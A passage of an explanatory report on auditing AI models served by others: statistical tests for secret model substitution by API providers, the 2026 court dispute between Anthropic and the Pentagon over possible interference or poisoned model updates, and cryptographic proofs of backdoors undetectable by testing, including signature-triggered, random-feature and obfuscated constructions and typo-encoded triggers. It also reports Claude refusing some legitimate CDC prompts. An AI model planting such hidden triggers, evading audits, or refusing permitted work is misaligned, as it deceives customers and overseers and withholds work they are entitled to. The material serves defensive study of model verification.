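where S_RR is the average similarity between two reference answers, S_HH the average between two answers from the hosted service, and S_RH the average between one of each. If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If they are 12, 12 and 9, D is 6. To find out whether 6 is large, a computer shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D. The customer concludes that the models differ if fewer than, for example, 5% of the shuffles give a value at least that high.

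Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar for each audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. One of Perplexity's models was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies they tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

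Later work found serious weaknesses in this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it detected fewer than 20% of quantised versions of smaller models, and usually about 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. The test could also raise a false alarm when the same model ran on different serving software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. Because the prompts can look like ordinary traffic, it is harder for a dishonest operator to spot the test and answer it with the genuine model.

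Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which makes changes far cheaper to detect. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models served by their makers or by other companies. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

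For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. Suppose both have a score of 5, and an update raises one of them to 5.001. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.02%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.0001, it rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears in the answers. The researchers found tied prompts for about three-quarters of the services they tried. They then monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes, including the Together AI redirect.

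Two methods from October 2026 are designed to detect substitution, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to pick different options, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. However, changing a model's instructions can also change its fingerprint. When the researchers made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, such as giving it a persona, every audit wrongly suggested a different model. Even a minor change, such as a neutral system prompt, caused frequent false alarms for some models.

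*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses this problem and a harder one, in which the company sends only every tenth request to the cheaper model. An honest host's choice of temperature or system prompt shifts all the answers somewhat, while a substitute model produces a few answers that are very improbable under the claimed model. The method scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model, adjusts the temperature to cancel the overall shift, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. On 26 honest services, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the researchers calibrated the older tests by Gao and Zhu to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests detected none of the one-in-ten substitutions.

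The table gives each test's size and main result. The tests targeted different kinds of change, so the results do not rank the tests. AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Requests per check | What the customer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Answers from a reference model | Detected a median of 77.4% of altered models; much weaker when only the precision dropped to 16 bits |
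| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | 10 | A service that returns probabilities | AUC 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied prompts | 15 | 250 earlier answers to the same prompts | AUC 0.9 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 stored answers from a trusted service | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |
| TokenRhythm Technologies | 200 | The claimed model's weights | Detected one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

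In one setting, TokenRhythm's method never detected when the previous release of the same Qwen model answered one in ten requests, even with 400 requests. Outsiders also can't use it to check a closed model, because they don't have the weights. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every day will raise about 18 of them a year.

Less formal monitoring can also work. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several models every day for weeks. Most models' scores stayed fairly stable, but Mistral's varied much more, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. A customer can do the same with a fixed set of its own prompts, which also tests the behaviour that matters to the customer.

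All of these tests can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a repaired server. They may catch a backdoor added later, even if no test prompt contains the trigger, because fine-tuning also slightly changes a model's other answers. No comparison with the baseline will reveal a backdoor that was already there when the customer took the first sample, because the baseline includes it.

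### The cost of closing the update channels

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't remotely update or repair their copies, so a published method for getting round its safeguards keeps working on them indefinitely. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) make this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*, written for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. The operator of a hosted service can fix such a flaw, but may not do so. FAR.AI ran its tests on DeepSeek's own hosted service, where a method published for an earlier model still worked.

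The problem is worst when the person holding the copy wants the flaw to remain. A law firm that runs the model for its own staff can at least install a corrected version if the maker releases one. But it has to learn that the version exists, test it and repeat any quantisation or fine-tuning, so it may run a model with a known flaw for months. A Chrome user, by contrast, gets a new Gemini Nano after restarting the browser. Until the firm updates, it can limit the damage by patching the software around the model, for example by adding a filter or tightening tool permissions. When a new version arrives, the firm can run it beside the old one on a set of saved prompts before switching, and keep the old file and its hash in case it needs to go back.

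## The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts examined how much control Anthropic keeps over its model Claude when it runs on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during a military operation. In court the Pentagon had to give its reasons in writing, and Anthropic answered with sworn statements about how the model reaches military networks. The Pentagon then dropped its claim about interference during operations, but still argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version with something harmful hidden inside. One court ruled for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon.

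### A dispute over permitted uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the government's dealings with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

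Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target on its own. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

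On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, an order his lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute.

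Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. A few days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It challenged one designation before Lin in California. It challenged the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had given that court sole authority over cases under the second statute.

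### Two legal definitions of supply-chain risk

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar its other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. Under either law, the official must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

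The two definitions share much of their wording, but they differ in who can pose the risk and what that person has to do.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
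| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the product or the information on it |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

A maker that secretly planted a backdoor to cripple a military system would probably meet both definitions. It was harder to decide whether a maker that openly limits what its model may do meets either one.

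### The Michael memorandum

The Pentagon's case rested on four pages written by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated them March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. He warned of "drift", the model degrading as Anthropic introduced new data. He also argued that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He added that, because the technology is opaque, an unapproved vendor change could introduce weaknesses that are hard to detect.

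To disable a running model, Anthropic would need a connection to the machine or help from someone with access to it. The drift Michael described would need a process that keeps updating the deployed weights with new data. A backdoor would need none of these, since it arrives with the weights. Michael did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this, and Lin found no description of the technical means in the Pentagon's record, even at a high level.

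He also had little evidence about Anthropic's intentions. He wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he said this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Such a call might delay an operation if the Pentagon honoured the contract, but it would not let Anthropic shut off the model, which would keep running whatever Anthropic answered.

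Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic put those reports into the record and suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

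### Anthropic's sworn account

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector and its main technical witness, described in a sworn declaration how a new version of Claude reaches the Pentagon. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and evaluate the model independently. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these evaluations. The model goes into use only after the Pentagon approves it.

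According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot then access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what people type into it. The model is static, so it does not degrade or change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a complete replacement, which must go through testing and approval again. This arrangement is usual on isolated networks, and it contradicts the claims about live interference and drift.

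Ramasamy also described the software around the weights. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or affect the model's answers.

Lin accepted this account at summary judgment, where a judge can decide a claim without a trial if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The Pentagon offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Michael's memorandum was a bare assertion, which does not create a dispute of fact. Lin therefore treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed, and treated the Pentagon as having conceded that its claim of live interference was unfounded.

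In court, "undisputed" means that the other side did not contest a claim, not that anyone independently verified it. Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and Lin's order describes no outside expert who inspected the servers, the network or the weights. A company's statements about its own product are normally weak evidence, but the Pentagon operated these systems with its contractors, had strong reasons to contradict Ramasamy and could have looked for a remote connection itself. It also relied on his description of the testing in one of its arguments. Its failure to contradict him is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had no live access to Claude on these networks, but we can infer little from it about Anthropic's hosted services.

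The case contains much less evidence about the weights. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. That is mildly reassuring, but a search for intrusions may not examine what a model has learned, and Lin's order gives no details of the audit's method.

### From live interference to a poisoned version

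On March 17 Michael submitted a declaration that repeated the original warning. He thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. He submitted a second declaration a week later, and in its section on Anthropic's access to its model he discussed only the risk from model updates.

In later filings, the Pentagon's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" and then deliver the poisoned version as an update. They called this "model poisoning", a term that usually refers to an attack by an outsider rather than by the model's maker.

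If Anthropic trained a future Claude to give subtly wrong answers whenever a prompt described a certain kind of operation, the model could pass the Pentagon's tests as long as none of them described one. It would then run unchanged on the isolated network, where Anthropic could not reach it, and still fail when such an operation began. Ramasamy's statements about access do not rule this out.

The new claim was therefore much harder to refute than the old one, and much less specific to Anthropic. Any company that supplies weights could try the same thing, and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon said that a loss of trust set Anthropic apart, and based this on the company's public criticism, its questions about the overseas operation and its refusal to accept the contract terms. Lin found that the Pentagon had no articulable basis for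 believing that Anthropic had interfered with its operations or planned to.

She also counted the change of argument as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. A more charitable reading is that officials may have dropped a mistake once they learned how the model was deployed, since Michael had already mentioned backdoors and hidden vendor changes in his memorandum. But in that case, as Lin pointed out, a conversation with Anthropic before the designation could have cleared up the mistake.

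### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the designation under section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks by an adversary, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to add unwanted functions in an update. If that possibility and a dispute with officials were enough to justify a designation, the Secretary could designate almost anyone he found difficult.

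She gave two answers to the argument about a poisoned version. First, the Pentagon tests every model before using it and had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a weakness introduced by Anthropic. Second, the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service, so fear about future versions did not justify acting before hearing from the company.

The second answer is stronger on engineering grounds, because a customer that controls its update channel can decline a new version and keep the old one while it investigates. The first answer settles who should win a lawsuit in which only one side presents evidence, but it leaves open whether tests of this kind can find a carefully hidden backdoor. That is a scientific question, and neither side tested it by experiment.

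Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.

Other evidence suggested that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.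 She left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argued that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". This concern applies even without a secret backdoor, and it is close to the reasoning that succeeded in Washington.

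### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. On April 8 it declined to block the FASCSA designation while the case was pending (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026), but it agreed to decide quickly. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges emphasized how little anyone can predict about a model's behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the government would still face a model that was "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

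On September 25 those two judges upheld the designation. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which the company had never hidden. For example, it has trained the model not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of general principles. Katsas quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who described these principles as including a balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

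Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The majority found that this amply supported the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk under the statute.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch, and the majority did not find that it had one. Bot Mutiny recounts that the judges reasoned instead that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer can freeze a model indefinitely, but it will fall further behind newer ones. If the military needs the newer ones, it has to keep accepting weights that somebody else has trained.

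This is a sound description of how a maker keeps influence without live access. It differs from the claim in Michael's memorandum because the influence ends at delivery and the customer can refuse the next version. It also applies to every customer that doesn't train its own models, whoever the maker is. Much of the training that the majority described was public. A published constitution gives users at least partial notice of how the model will behave, even if nobody can predict exactly how the model will apply it in an unfamiliar situation.

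In one of the best-documented refusals, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after learning of it, and nothing in the record before Lin indicated that the CDC suspected malice. The incident is evidence that a maker's safety measures can interfere with a government user's legitimate work. But it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military model, partly because the CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Lin's order doesn't specify whether the refusals came from the weights or from the safeguards around them.

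The majority read FASCSA as requiring no bad motive, so it did not need evidence of sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, a company that designs its model to decline certain tasks manipulates the product so as to deny its function. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but considered this irrelevant. It also gave considerable deference to the Pentagon's judgement on national security. The ruling means that officials had enough support to find a risk in the statutory sense, not that the judges thought Anthropic was likely to harm the military.

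The majority also rejected the procedural arguments. It accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It judged any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and had its objections considered before Hegseth rejected them in June.

The two courts do not contradict each other on most technical matters. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts disagree sharply about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's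 "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about the meaning of "manipulate". The word ends a list in the statute that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded from the surrounding words and the law's history that it refers to subversive acts carried out by deception, so it could not cover what she called "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the hearing she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, she did not address the free speech question.

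Her reading would separate a hidden function from a restriction the maker announces. This distinction is useful to a customer assessing a model, because the customer can plan around a known restriction, negotiate over it or choose another supplier, but cannot respond in these ways to behaviour it has not discovered. The majority's definition puts both under the same label. Someone who hears only that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk could easily assume that investigators had found a hidden function in Claude, but the designation under FASCSA required no such finding.

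Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

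On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the FASCSA designation stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. The government also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A rehearing would largely concern what Congress meant by "manipulate", which judges can decide without anyone examining Claude's weights.

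## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by testing

Judge Lin's ruling relied partly on the Pentagon's tests of each new version of Claude. Such tests measure how a model usually behaves, but they are much less reliable at finding a backdoor, because the tester has to guess the trigger chosen by whoever planted it. Since 2022 cryptographers have proved that no feasible amount of testing can find some backdoors, and that in a few kinds of model, reading the weights can't find them either.

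### Ordinary tests against a chosen trigger

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible sequences. A tester who tries a million different sequences covers about 8 in every billion of them. At a thousand prompts a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years, and a fourth token would multiply that by 50,000.

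Testers can often do better than guessing at random. If the trigger is a charity's name, they can find it by trying each name on a list of charities. Specialised detectors can also find many backdoors that attackers plant by ordinary training. But a large number of tests that find nothing is not by itself good evidence that a model has no backdoor.

If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, a test of n random inputs will find no misbehavior with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a tester who finds no misbehavior in 3,000 random inputs can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs.

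Testing estimates a model's failure rate only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Evaluators who sample prompts from routine intelligence work can estimate how often the model fails in that work, but they learn nothing about prompts written by someone who knows the trigger and can make the model fail every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest company. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company can still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which few details to change to guarantee approval.

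### A backdoor that responds only to a signature

Goldwasser and her co-authors gave "undetectable" a precise meaning. A dishonest trainer produces a model together with a secret key, and the key lets its holder alter any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the holder wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the gap

| Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honestly trained model] |

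is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version. In the white-box version, A receives the training data as well as the weights, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out.

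Their first construction can put a backdoor in any model by adding a check for a digital signature. Model makers use signatures to protect their files from tampering, but here the maker uses one against the customer. Let h be the honest model, w the main content of a loan application, y the decision the attacker wants, and σ a block of bits in places that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amounts. The backdoored model h′ works as follows:

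h′(w, y, σ) = y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The model contains only the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. Since h and h′ can differ only on inputs with a valid signature, anyone who finds an input on which they differ has forged a signature. The proof therefore needs only a secure signature scheme and inputs long enough to hold a signature. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on that assumption. Even a bank that has caught many altered applications can't use them to work out how to alter another.

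Someone who reads the weights can't find a triggering input either, but they may notice that a loan model contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) don't try to hide the checker, so their construction is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. The same paper shows how to rebuild any network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves every weight unchanged. That would protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, but it would also look suspicious to a customer who tried to fine-tune the model and saw no change.

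The proof covers models that output a label or a number, but the idea carries over to language models, where the signature could be a string of characters in the prompt. The operator of a hosted service could also run the signature check in ordinary code beside the model instead of putting it in the weights. A customer with only black-box access therefore can't rule out a competently built backdoor by testing, whatever the budget. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. It reports considerable computing overhead and notes that the scheme depends on users having only black-box access.

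### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction in the 2022 paper survives a full reading of the weights, but only for particular training methods. The main one, random Fourier features, produces a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

The numbers g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the weights w_i, which determine how much each wave counts towards the total.

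The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the model's decision. To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from ones drawn from the original distribution. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), whose difficulty is also the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, which relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

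The attacker follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A customer could demand proof that the trainer used the right algorithm and data, and still receive a backdoored model.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all their weights, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The secret is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference.

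Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that fool the random-feature model at least as well as the attacker's do. The construction therefore hides the tampering but gives the attacker little advantage over outsiders.

Their own construction gives the attacker a real advantage, and it works in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker's secret is again a vector, but here adding it to an input changes the input substantially while leaving the output almost unchanged. In a demonstration on clothing images, the researchers altered a picture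 of an ankle boot in this way. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of a boot. An attacker could use such pairs to get an altered input past a system meant to detect differences. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs this close.

Even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose this backdoor. An exhaustive search could find the secret vector, but honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly identical outputs, so finding such a pair is weak evidence of a backdoor. A test might still flag backdoored networks more often than clean ones, but by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With hundredfold compression, that limit is about ten percentage points.

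Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use. A trainer could publish the secret vector to prove that they trained the model, and anyone could check the proof with two queries.

Language models normally train their first layer along with the rest, so they don't meet the first condition. Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the earlier ideas to already trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and his co-authors consider these settings more practical than their own, but the two papers rely on different assumptions and weaker notions of undetectability.

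### Obfuscated networks and transformers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves a white-box result for a much wider range of models. It assumes that vendors obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but outsiders can't understand it. The proof uses a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

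In this scheme, an honest vendor converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest vendor adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short seed into a longer number that looks random. It stores a number r and activates when the input conceals a seed s for which G(s) = r.

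To see why nobody can detect this, suppose r is random. If seeds have 128 bits and r has 256, there are 2^128 seeds but 2^256 possible values of r, so the chance that any seed produces r is at most 1 in 2^128. The backdoor would almost certainly never activate, so the program would behave exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. In the actual attack, the vendor picks a secret seed and sets r to the output of G on that seed. No efficient test can distinguish this output from a random number, so none can distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one.

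For language models, the delivered product contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a seed hidden in the prompt switches between them. The proof assumes there is a way to hide the seed in ordinary text. The paper's example is a pattern of typos, in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt of at least 128 words. The researchers acknowledge that correcting the spelling before the prompt reaches the model would defeat this version, but they expect that modified attacks could get around such fixes.

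Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and his co-authors regard this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. The theorem shows that a customer can't tell an obfuscated backdoored model from an obfuscated honest one, but not that either would pass for an ordinary set of weights. Customers who received an obfuscated model today would have good reason to ask why it was obfuscated.

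Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no efficient attacker can activate the backdoor without the key, even with access to the weights. The design does not have full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still recognise that the model has a hidden function, but could not make it run to see what it does.

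### Backdoors planted only through training data

The maker of a model can write to its weights directly. An attacker who can only corrupt the training data has less power, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). Suppose such an attacker plants a backdoor by labelling some training examples as triggers and others as normal, and the trained model then recognises new triggers. The training procedure has in effect learned the attacker's rule from examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use corrupted data to plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples.

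Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the sum of all 16 numbers after each was multiplied by a secret number. The models fitted most of the training examples, but on new lists both the attacker and the defender did no better than guessing.

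However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a tester usually lacks. Kaneko's theorem concerns working out the full rule from such examples, not finding the first one. It also doesn't apply when an attacker edits the weights or rigs the random numbers, as happens in all the known cryptographic backdoors. A customer therefore has more to fear in principle from a dishonest maker than from a stranger who slipped mislabelled examples into the training data.

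### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

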